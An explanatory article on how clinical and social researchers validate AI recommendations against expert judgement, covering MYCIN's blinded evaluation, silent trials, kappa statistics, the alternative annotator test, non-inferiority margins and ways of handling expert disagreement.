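# Validating AI recommendations against expert judgement in clinical and social research

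## What does it mean to check an AI recommendation against expert judgement?

Validating an AI system's recommendations means testing whether they are good enough to act on. A recommendation proposes an action, a classification or a conclusion that someone may follow, such as an antibiotic for a patient or the label "hostile" for a social media post. Language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to reply to what a user types, now produce both kinds of recommendation. Doctors and social researchers often test them against human experts, because many of their questions can't be settled by an instrument reading or a later event. The practice is older than language models; researchers at Stanford were testing a medical program this way in the 1970s.

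A person with asthma whose inhaler has stopped helping might ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital. The chatbot may send someone with a harmless cough to the emergency department, or tell someone in danger to see a doctor in a day or two. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health made the second error in 33 of 64 replies to written emergencies. As Handler (2026) points out in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, no professional oversees tools of this kind at the moment when the patient decides.

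The second case comes from social research. A political scientist wants to know whether supporters of one party write more hostile posts than supporters of another, and has a language model label 10,000 posts from each side. Suppose that exactly 1,000 posts on each side are hostile and that the model finds all of them. Suppose also that it mistakes rough jokes for hostility in 2% of the harmless posts on one side and 8% on the other, where people joke more roughly. The model will then count 1,180 hostile posts for one party and 1,720 for the other, even though the true counts are equal and 95.5% of its labels are correct. The false finding may go into a journal or a platform's moderation policy, and readers will see only the totals.

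### Three roles for the expert

An expert can supply the reference standard, the answer that a test treats as correct. For example, three physicians might read a written case and agree that it calls for an ambulance, and researchers would then mark the chatbot against that answer. An expert can also act as a comparator, which is whatever researchers compare the AI's performance with, such as doctors who take the same test, usual care, or no action. Or the expert may be a reviewer, who approves, changes or rejects each output in the course of work. In the project on hostile posts, two trained coders who label a sample from scratch supply the reference standard. Another coder who labels the same sample is a comparator, and an assistant who scrolls through the model's labels and corrects the ones that look wrong is a reviewer.

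Success in one of these arrangements doesn't show that an AI would succeed in the others. A chatbot that matches a panel on 80% of cases may be better or worse than an ordinary doctor, who might match the same panel on 70% or on 95%. A chatbot that beats ordinary doctors may still make mistakes that those doctors would miss when reading its fluent answers between patients. Reviewers may approve most of an AI's outputs because the outputs are good or because the reviewers are inattentive. To find out which, researchers have to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

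*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these arrangements. Its benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, uses real requests for advice that physicians had sent to specialists. In a randomised study, 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for such cases with and without AI help. The help improved their plans, but physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone, and they frequently left out valuable suggestions that the AI had made. The study shows how much of a good answer the person deciding can leave out, but it is an imperfect test of review because the physicians consulted a chatbot at will and did not have to sign off its answers one by one.

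The kind of error matters as well as the number. An AI system can recommend an action that nobody should take (an error of commission) or fail to recommend one that someone should take (an error of omission). A test that counts only errors of commission would give a perfect score to a system that recommends nothing. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that made no recommendations, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Among the AI systems, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The same model can score very differently on the two kinds of error. In *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omission, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission harm and 1.13 for omission harm, where 3 is the worst possible score. When a model labels posts, the equivalent errors are marking a harmless post as hostile and missing a hostile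 one.

### From written cases to live use

Medical researchers usually recommend a series of tests that starts far from patients and moves closer. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out a typical order: development on past records, tests on data from other places and later periods, silent running, early use by clinicians, a randomised trial, and surveillance after release. Language models are commonly tested on written cases first.

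Written cases are cheap to produce, and they let researchers include rare emergencies or change one detail while keeping the rest the same. They cannot show what happens when a frightened person types only half the symptoms. A model may also score well on them because it is familiar with the format. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers altered medical multiple-choice questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers". The medical reasoning stayed the same, but accuracy fell sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third. Handler also cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, which found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

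Tests on retrospective records use data from real patients or real posts, with all its gaps and oddities, and the outcome is often known. The most useful of these tests is external validation, which uses people, sites or texts that were not used to build the system and is preferably done by independent researchers. Developers who instead hold back a random part of their own archive are testing on data with the same quirks as the training data.

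*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original records, its AUC was 0.90. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The team then ran the model silently, generating predictions for new patients as they came to the clinic without showing them to the treating clinicians. On 523 kidneys from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

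The team first suspected a difference in patients, because the new ones were younger than those in the archive and more often had obstructions on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The file format caused most of the problem. The archive images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.85. A retrained version reached 0.91 on a further 711 kidneys.

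Hiding the predictions from the clinicians also protected the reference standard. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually needed an operation, so the reference standard depended on a clinical decision. If the surgeons had seen the predictions, they might have operated on some children because the model predicted obstruction, and those predictions would then have counted as correct.

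Silent trials, which hide an AI system's outputs from clinicians, cannot measure automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital project that hid the outputs from radiologists, and lists removing the risk of this bias as an advantage. A global review summarised in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how teams run them.

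A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or clinics by chance to work with the AI or without it. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference in decisions or health is probably due to the AI. The trial tests the system together with the people who use it, so an accurate system can still fail if they ignore or misread it. A trial of a few thousand patients may be too small to reveal a rare harm, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. Randomised trials also don't always involve live care. Wu and colleagues randomised physicians, but those physicians wrote plans for past cases, so the plans did not affect any patient's treatment.

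Monitoring after release can detect harms too rare to appear in a trial. It can also detect drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that worsens a system's performance. Cause and effect are harder to establish here, because there may be no group without the AI and because the AI's warnings change what happens next. If a warning leads a doctor to give a drug in time, the predicted crisis doesn't happen and the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found that direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice remains limited.

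Few systems need all of these tests. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, another scoping review, recommends validation stages in proportion to a system's intended use, its possible consequences and how easily people can reverse them. A hospital system that could miss an emergency needs more of the tests because the hospital can't undo that error. The political scientist can relabel 20,000 posts next week, so a hand-labelled sample and fresh checks on later batches may be enough.

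### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

MYCIN was a Stanford program that asked questions about a patient with a serious infection and recommended antibiotics, using rules its developers had drawn up from specialists' knowledge. In two early studies, specialists approved about 75% of its advice on bacterial infections of the blood. The developers had wanted 90%, but they recount in *The Problem of Evaluation* that they were unsure how to interpret the result. The specialists knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague; one remarked that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. Also, nobody had measured how often specialists would approve one another's advice.

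Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems in one design. A physician who did not know how MYCIN handled meningitis chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The researchers summarised each case up to the point of treatment and collected ten prescriptions for it: MYCIN's, those of five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then received the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format. They did not know who the prescribers were, or that one of them was a program. The researchers asked them to write down their own choice first and then to class each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.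 This produced 800 ratings.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases with approval from a majority, five or more of the eight raters (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
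| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest at 65%, while the five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. It beat the best specialist by two ratings out of eighty, and it only tied with the treatment actually given when judged by majority approval among the raters. With only ten cases, these results support little more than the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists.

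Because the raters were blinded, their opinion of computers could not explain the ranking. We cannot tell from the study how large that prejudice had been. MYCIN's approval fell from 75% before blinding to 65% under it, but the disease, the cases and the raters had all changed, so the two figures are not comparable. The uniform format mattered as much as the secrecy, because a list of drugs reveals little about its author. A chatbot's long answer may reveal its origin by style alone, so the same precaution is harder to apply now.

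The human prescribers also provided a realistic benchmark. In a later analysis of the same ratings, MYCIN's developers found that two raters agreed only 59% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. The raters accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Researchers often report kappa, a measure that subtracts chance agreement, for this reason. With raters this divided, no one could have scored 90%. When the developers scored the outside specialists by one another's ratings, the specialists averaged about 70%, somewhat better than the Stanford prescribers, though they may have looked at the list of prescriptions before committing themselves.

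The rankings depended on the reference standard. Specialist 5 received approval in only 42.5% of the panel's ratings but never missed a treatable organism, and so ties for first place with MYCIN when judged by the laboratory's eventual finding. The developers preferred the panel because a sensible prescription covers the likely organisms, and the laboratory may later find a rare one that no expert would have expected. Patients also sometimes die under the best treatment and recover under the wrong one. MYCIN therefore counted as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if all of them turned out to be wrong.

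In this study the outside specialists supplied the reference standard, the Stanford doctors were comparators, and no one acted as a reviewer. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising physicians would accept MYCIN's advice and how it would affect patients, neither of which they could have learned from ratings of old records.

### Double coding in content analysis

Content analysis, the systematic sorting of texts into categories, has a safeguard similar to the blinded panel. Two or more coders study a codebook, a set of written definitions with examples, and independently label the same sample of texts. The researchers calculate how often the labels agree, discuss the disagreements, clarify the definitions and repeat the process on new texts. They divide the remaining material among the coders only when agreement is high enough.

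Independence matters for the same reason as blinding did in the meningitis study. A coder who can see a label from a colleague or a language model may be swayed by it, and the agreement figure then measures deference. If the political scientist's assistant corrects the model's labels on screen, the corrected labels are not independent of the model, and using them as the reference standard would make the model look more accurate than it is. The assistant has to label the sample before seeing the model's output.

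In the cases Yu and colleagues used, a laboratory could eventually identify the organism in the patient's spinal fluid, but no later test can show whether a post was hostile, because the codebook defines what "hostile" means. When two coders disagree, one of them may have been careless, or the definition may be too vague to apply. Coders can also agree on the wrong label because both miss the irony of a community they do not know, and a model that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

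## How is agreement between an AI and experts measured?

Percent agreement, or concordance, is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. The raters may be two people, or a person and an AI. Some of that agreement is due to chance, and the chance share is large when one answer is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

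Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if they assigned labels at random but each used every label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. For the specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions, kappa is only about 0.18.

Suppose now that experts and an AI sort 1,000 patients' messages into emergencies and everything else:

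| | Experts: emergency | Experts: not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: emergency | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| AI: not an emergency | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The AI and the expert agree on 940 of 1,000 messages, or 94%. Each labels 5% of the messages "emergency", so by chance both would say "emergency" for 0.25% of messages (5% of 5%) and "not an emergency" for 90.25% (95% of 95%). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

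The kappa of 0.37 is a better warning than the 94% agreement, but neither figure shows that the AI missed 30 of the 50 emergencies. An AI that never called anything an emergency would have higher agreement, 95%, and a kappa of 0. Another AI might catch all 50 emergencies but raise 139 false alarms. Its agreement would be only 86% and its kappa would also be about 0.37, although its errors would worry a hospital for very different reasons. Researchers therefore have to report missed emergencies and false alarms separately.

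Overall scores have the same problem. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,586 decisions drawn from American cancer guidelines. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 30.2% of them fully right, and four other models got between 31.5% and 32.5%. But in 20.6% of the decisions, GPT-5.5 either went ahead when the guideline required more information or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible for it. The seven more cautious models, including those four, did this in between 4.2% and 7.7% of decisions.

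### When nearly all cases fall in one category

Kappa can also be close to zero when two raters agree most of the time. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to tag health questions by features such as urgency and topic. Two physicians independently rated how reasonable the tags were on 80 questions, using a five-point scale. They gave the same score 83% to 87% of the time, depending on the feature, yet their kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18.

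The physicians gave nearly every tag a 4 or a 5. When two raters approve almost everything, chance agreement is nearly as high as observed agreement, and kappa then depends on a handful of cases. Suppose two reviewers each reject 3 tags out of 100. If they reject entirely different tags, they agree 94% of the time and kappa is −0.03. If they have one rejected tag in common, agreement rises to 96% and kappa rises to 0.31.

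Rajkomar and colleagues treat the low kappa as a statistical artefact and conclude that the physicians agreed. Both physicians did find nearly all the tags acceptable, but they found too few bad tags for the ratings to show whether they would have picked out the same ones, and two lenient reviewers would have produced much the same figures.

A low kappa in a lopsided sample can also reflect real disagreement. In the same study, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tagged 4,967 questions. They agreed on the user's region for 96.9% of the questions and on the type of user for the same share, but kappa was 0.77 for region and 0.92 for user type because one answer dominated the region tags more heavily. On whether a question needed clarification, the models agreed 92.8% of the time with a kappa of 0.17. Those two figures imply that both models gave the rarer tag to about one in ten of the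 questions that received it from either model, so someone looking for unclear questions would get very different lists from the two models.

Some researchers also report a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which sets chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question. In the emergency example this would be 0.88, which makes the AI look good again and hides the missed emergencies. The table of counts is more useful than any of these coefficients, and readers can calculate all of them from it.

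### Ordered categories, many raters and numerical scores

Weighted kappa is meant for ordered categories. It treats ratings that are close together, such as "partly right" and "right", as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are further apart, such as "wrong" and "right". Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and several kinds of scale.

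The intraclass correlation, which is used for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from differences between the raters. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists scored reports written by doctors and by 16 AI models. The correlations ranged from 0.748 to 0.940 across nine aspects of the reports, such as diagnosis and dosage.

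These values are high, but they describe the average of five specialists' scores. By the standard conversion, 0.748 for an average of five corresponds to about 0.37 for one specialist, so a clinic with a single reviewer should expect much less consistency. The correlation also depends on how much the reports differ in quality. For prescriptions, it was 0.903 among the AI reports and 0.668 among the doctors' reports, probably partly because the models varied so widely. One model gave the same diagnosis in 42 of 60 cases, and experts can easily agree that such a model is worse than a good one.

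### Experts' agreement with one another

As with MYCIN, an AI's agreement with experts has to be compared with the experts' agreement with one another. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark AI-written answers to 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.612. They agreed far less on how difficult the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208. An AI that reached a kappa of 0.6 with one of these physicians on correctness would agree with them about as well as a colleague would, but the same kappa would be poor if the experts agreed with one another at 0.9.

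Nine AI models then marked the same answers. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. This isn't directly comparable with the physicians' agreement with one another, 0.612, because a majority verdict reduces the effect of individual errors, so most raters will agree with it more closely than with one another. Philipp and colleagues therefore compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709, slightly higher than the model's.

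The comparison between Gemini 3 Flash and the physicians was not quite equal, because the physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. They did so more often on difficult questions, and the analysis dropped those abstentions. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, so its kappa includes answers that some of the physicians chose not to judge.

Experts' agreement with a machine can also be too high if they see its rating before giving their own. Zhang and colleagues used a computer program to rate their models' answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and asked two oncologists to check the ratings. The weighted kappa between the program and the oncologists was 0.939 for one and 0.790 for the other. Both oncologists could see the program's ratings as they worked, so some of this agreement may be deference. The oncologists' agreement with each other was 0.757, but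 this figure is based on only 25 items, and they had seen the program's ratings on those too.

### The alternative annotator test

Leaving out one expert at a time can also help researchers decide whether an AI can replace human annotators, the people who label data. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) argue that measures such as kappa have no agreed pass mark. Their test gives a yes-or-no answer and needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

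Suppose that three coders and a language model independently label the same 100 posts as hostile or harmless. The political scientist who wants to use the model would then proceed as follows:

1. Set one coder aside. For each post, work out what share of the remaining coders gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the absent coder.
2. Count the posts on which the model does at least as well as the absent coder, and those on which the coder does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. Suppose the results are 85 for the model and 90 for the coder.
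3. Subtract an allowance, ε (epsilon), from the coder's share, because human labels cost more time and money. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With an allowance of 0.2, the coder's 90% becomes 70%.
4. Use a paired t-test, a standard test for differences between matched measurements, to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than the coder's reduced share.
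5. Repeat this for each coder, and correct for the number of tests, since more tests bring more lucky passes.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of coders whom the model beats in this sense. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

In this example, the model's label was better than the absent coder's on 10 posts, worse on 15 and tied on 75. The model did at least as well as the coder on 85% of posts, which is significantly higher than the required 70%, so it still "wins". With an allowance of 0.1, it would have to exceed 80%, and 100 posts would be too few to establish that. A win therefore means that the model is not worse than the coder by more than the allowance.

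Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the ten, given a suitable prompt, but results varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed for colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. A doctor looking for melanoma needs both, so a pass on the whole dataset would not be enough.

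The test assumes that there is no independent correct answer and uses the group of annotators as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the best possible result by always predicting the annotators' majority vote. A model that correctly disagreed with the majority would therefore score worse than one that repeated the majority's mistakes.

The group can also be a weak standard. In one task, crowd workers sorted the relationship between two words into 16 categories, and any two of them agreed only 33% of the time. Two models matched the majority label in only 38% and 39% of cases, yet passed because the test measures whether a model does about as well as another crowd worker. I would not want to base a study on labels of that quality. The pass also depended on having plenty of data. When the researchers repeatedly drew three annotators and 100 items at random, no model's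 average winning rate on this task exceeded 0.24. A model may therefore fail the test only because the sample is too small.

The basic version of the test for categories also treats all errors alike. Suppose three doctors sort 100 messages and agree perfectly that five are emergencies, while an AI calls none of them an emergency. The AI ties with the doctor left out on 95 messages and does worse on five, so its share is 95% and the doctor's is 100%. The allowance of 0.2 for experts lowers the doctor's share to 80%, so the AI passes against all three doctors despite missing every emergency. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for data in which one label is rare, and a medical team would need either that version or a separate test on the emergencies.

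The allowance is the hardest part to defend in medicine. It is largest for experts because they are expensive, so the AI gets the most leeway in tasks where mistakes may do the most damage. That may be reasonable for sorting restaurant reviews, but for treatment recommendations, the acceptable loss should depend on how it would affect patients. The researchers suggest requiring a higher winning rate when the stakes are high, but this changes how many annotators the model must beat, not the allowance for each one.

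### Non-inferiority

Each comparison in the alternative annotator test is a kind of non-inferiority test. It checks whether a new method is worse than the existing one by less than a stated margin, the largest loss people will accept. Medical researchers use these tests when a new treatment is cheaper or easier than the old one and only has to be nearly as good.

Researchers often claim only that they found "no significant difference" between the AI and the experts. Suppose that doctors catch 90 of 100 emergencies and an AI catches 84 of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from the AI catching 15 fewer emergencies per hundred to catching 3 more. If the hospital could accept a loss of at most 5 per hundred, this study would not show that the AI is good enough.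 A smaller study would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so counting its absence as success gives researchers an incentive to collect less data.

An AI can also be significantly worse than doctors in the statistical sense and still count as non-inferior. With 4,000 emergencies in each group, doctors might catch 90% and the AI 88%. The confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, which excludes zero but is within the hospital's margin of 5. The hospital could then weigh the small loss against a benefit such as a much faster answer.

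The team has to fix the margin before it sees the results, because a team that already knows its interval ends at 3.4 points can easily find reasons why 4 is acceptable. The team also has to justify the margin in terms of consequences, such as how many additional missed emergencies would be tolerable and what patients would get in return.

Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 (confidence interval 0.619 to 0.754), and the German physicians averaged 0.709 (0.668 to 0.746). Philipp and colleagues point out that overlapping intervals do not establish equivalence. The lower end of the model's interval is 0.09 below the physicians' average, and the study had no margin for judging whether a gap that large would be acceptable. Such a margin would also be difficult to choose for kappa, since a loss of 0.09 could come from harmless disagreements about wording or from dangerous answers that the model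 marked as correct.

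## What should the AI be compared with when experts disagree?

To measure agreement, researchers need an answer to compare the AI's with, and experts often give more than one. In part of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, two to five physicians judged whether the same AI reply met the same criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases. Researchers have to decide what counts as correct in such cases, and the right decision depends on why the experts disagreed.

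### Three sources of disagreement

Experts may disagree because one of them has made a mistake. A tired doctor overlooks an allergy in the notes, or a coder clicks the wrong label. The reference standard should then be the answer that the expert would have given with more care, and researchers can get closer to it by adding raters, training them better or asking them to look again. Experts can also contradict their own earlier judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding between normal tissue and cancer, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

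A case may also contain too little information for anyone to settle it. If a blurred photograph of a dark spot could show either a harmless growth or a melanoma, asking more dermatologists won't settle the diagnosis. Researchers can supply the missing facts or accept "find out more" as the correct answer. In HealthBench, physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. The graders split on 28.0% of cases when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but on only 13.4% when medicine had no clear answer, about the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Better-written cases would therefore remove some disagreement, but the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

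Some researchers drop the unclear cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 cases and kept only the 318 in which all three dermatologists judged the photographs good enough to grade. This makes the standard more reliable, but the resulting accuracy doesn't apply to the poor photographs that patients will also send.

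Finally, experts may agree on the facts but apply different standards. A blood pressure of 135/85 counts as hypertension under the main American guideline but not under the Japanese one. One oncologist may recommend another round of chemotherapy for a few more weeks of life, while a colleague advises against it because of the side effects. Two coders may disagree about whether a cruel joke between friends is hostile. Adding raters only shows which view is more common. The researchers have to say whose standard they are using, or report a separate result for each standard.

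The choice of expert can change the results a great deal. In Basu's *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two physicians marked the same 100 AI answers to questions about patients' records. The lenient physician accepted 26 answers because their core was right, while the strict one required complete answers and accepted 13. In one case the AI had named one of five cancer screening recommendations, and only the lenient physician accepted the answer.

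Researchers can rarely tell from the labels alone which of these causes explains a disagreement. They can find out more by asking the experts for their reasons and by showing some cases to the same expert twice.

### Voting and consensus methods

In a majority vote, experts label each case independently, and the most common label becomes the reference standard. Voting takes little effort and corrects occasional individual mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time on some difficult kind of case, the majority is right only 35% of the time, so voting makes a common mistake more likely to become the standard. Voting also hides how much the experts disagreed, since a five-to-four vote produces the same label as a nine-to-zero vote.

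An even number of experts can tie. For *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists classified skin growths, and the researchers excluded tied cases from the accuracy figures, which removed some of the hardest ones. Philipp and colleagues gave 3,600 of their German questions to two physicians each and added a third if the two disagreed, so the standard for a disputed answer usually depended on one person's opinion.

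Experts can instead label the cases alone, then meet to explain their reasons and look at the evidence again until they settle on one label. This works well for correcting oversights, because a doctor who missed an allergy will usually change her mind when a colleague points it out. But a junior doctor may also give in to a professor who is wrong, and discussion can't supply information that the case lacks. The final label also looks just as certain as one that everybody agreed on from the start, so researchers should keep the original labels too.

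The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, reduces the influence of rank. An organiser sends the experts a questionnaire, which they answer separately and anonymously. The organiser then sends back a summary of the group's answers, often with people's reasons, and each expert may revise their answers. The rounds continue until agreement reaches a level fixed in advance, such as 75%, or the answers stop changing. An expert who learns from the summary that she is alone in her view may feel pressure to move towards the group, even if she has learned nothing new about the case. Agreement also rises if dissenters get tired of the process and drop out.

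The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method combines private ratings with a meeting, and does not require the experts to agree. Wu and colleagues used its scale in their NOHARM benchmark. It usually works as follows:

1. The organisers review the research and write a detailed list of situations in which a doctor might use a treatment.
2. About nine experts from different specialties privately rate the treatment in each situation from 1 to 9. A 9 means that the expected benefits far outweigh the expected harms, a 5 means that they are about equal, and a 1 means that the harms far outweigh the benefits. Cost does not count.
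3. The experts meet. Each of them sees how the group voted and where their own rating falls, and a moderator leads a discussion of the disagreements.
4. They rate every situation again in private.
5. The organisers take the median, or middle, rating. A median of 7 to 9 makes the treatment appropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain, and 1 to 3 inappropriate. But if at least three of nine experts choose 1 to 3 and at least three choose 7 to 9, the treatment counts as uncertain whatever the median.

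The method preserves some disagreement, but it gives the label "uncertain" to two different situations. In one, all nine experts choose 5 because they think the benefits and harms balance. In the other, four experts choose 2 and five choose 8, and both groups are fairly sure of their ratings. The result also depends on who is invited, because doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it more highly than doctors who don't.

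### Standards that keep the disagreement

The simplest way to reflect expert disagreement in the comparison is to accept several answers. The specialists who judged MYCIN could class a prescription as an acceptable alternative to their own, and a research team today might accept any diagnosis that at least a third of its panel named. The AI is then not penalised for giving an answer that only a sizeable minority of experts support. But an AI that always chose the least popular acceptable answer would score as well as one that always chose the most popular.

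Researchers can also use the spread of expert opinion as the label. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a paper on AI for diagnosing endometriosis, suggests this for cases in which radiologists interpret an ultrasound sign differently. If two of three radiologists saw the sign, the label would be two-thirds instead of "yes". However, three opinions are a weak basis for a probability, because three other radiologists might have split differently.

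Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, developed a method that accounts for this second kind of uncertainty. They tested AI classifiers that chose among 419 skin conditions from photographs. For each case, several dermatologists had listed possible diagnoses, usually in order of likelihood. Earlier researchers had scored each diagnosis by giving it one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on. They then treated the diagnosis with the most points as the single correct answer.

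In one case, six dermatologists assessed the same growth. Five listed melanoma and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, but haemangioma was ranked first more often. If tied diagnoses each get full points, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33. One classifier's top three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma. Judged against only the highest-scoring diagnosis, that classifier was correct, even though it left out a cancer that five of the six dermatologists had listed.

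Stutz and colleagues instead treat the dermatologists' lists as evidence about an unknown set of probabilities. A statistical model draws 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the lists. In each draw, the most probable diagnosis counts as correct, and the classifier's score for the case is the share of draws in which its suggestions include that diagnosis. The average score over all cases is the uncertainty-adjusted accuracy. On the disputed growth, the classifier that left out melanoma scored 0.70 with one statistical model and 0.52 with another. A classifier that listed both diagnoses scored 1 and 0.99.

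In at least a quarter of all cases, the most probable diagnosis was clearly uncertain. Overall accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, so a developer who claims a two-point lead over a rival on data like these should show that the lead holds across the draws. The classifiers typically scored higher under the single-label method than under the new one. When they had to name the same two or three leading diagnoses as the dermatologists, their accuracy fell steeply and their ranking changed.

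The method has a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists, and more trust makes the draws more alike. The setting has no correct value, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values. The method also cannot show whether the dermatologists disagreed because the photograph was unclear or because some of them made mistakes.

### Rubrics in HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

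Researchers can compare a diagnosis with a list of diagnoses, but medical advice has no single correct version, so they often score free text with a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write for each question. For HealthBench, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares the design of its own Chinese benchmark with HealthBench's, reports that HealthBench has a median of 11 criteria per conversation and that AI models generated most of its conversations.

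Each criterion describes something a reply should or should not contain, specifically enough for a grader to mark it present or absent. Desirable content earns up to 10 points, and an error or safety risk loses up to 10. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria", which cover recurring matters such as emergency referrals, apply to many.

Suppose that a user writes that her father suddenly can't lift his right arm. The physicians might write this rubric:

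| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance immediately | +10 |
| Explains that this may be a stroke | +5 |
| Tells the user to note when the symptoms began | +5 |
| Suggests giving the father aspirin while waiting | −8 |

The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, here 20. A reply that meets all four criteria gets 12 out of 20, or 60%. A reply that leaves out the ambulance, meets the other two positive criteria and doesn't mention aspirin gets 50%, even though the father could die as a result. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because good points can make up for bad ones, and uses a threshold instead. A model's overall HealthBench score is the average over all conversations.

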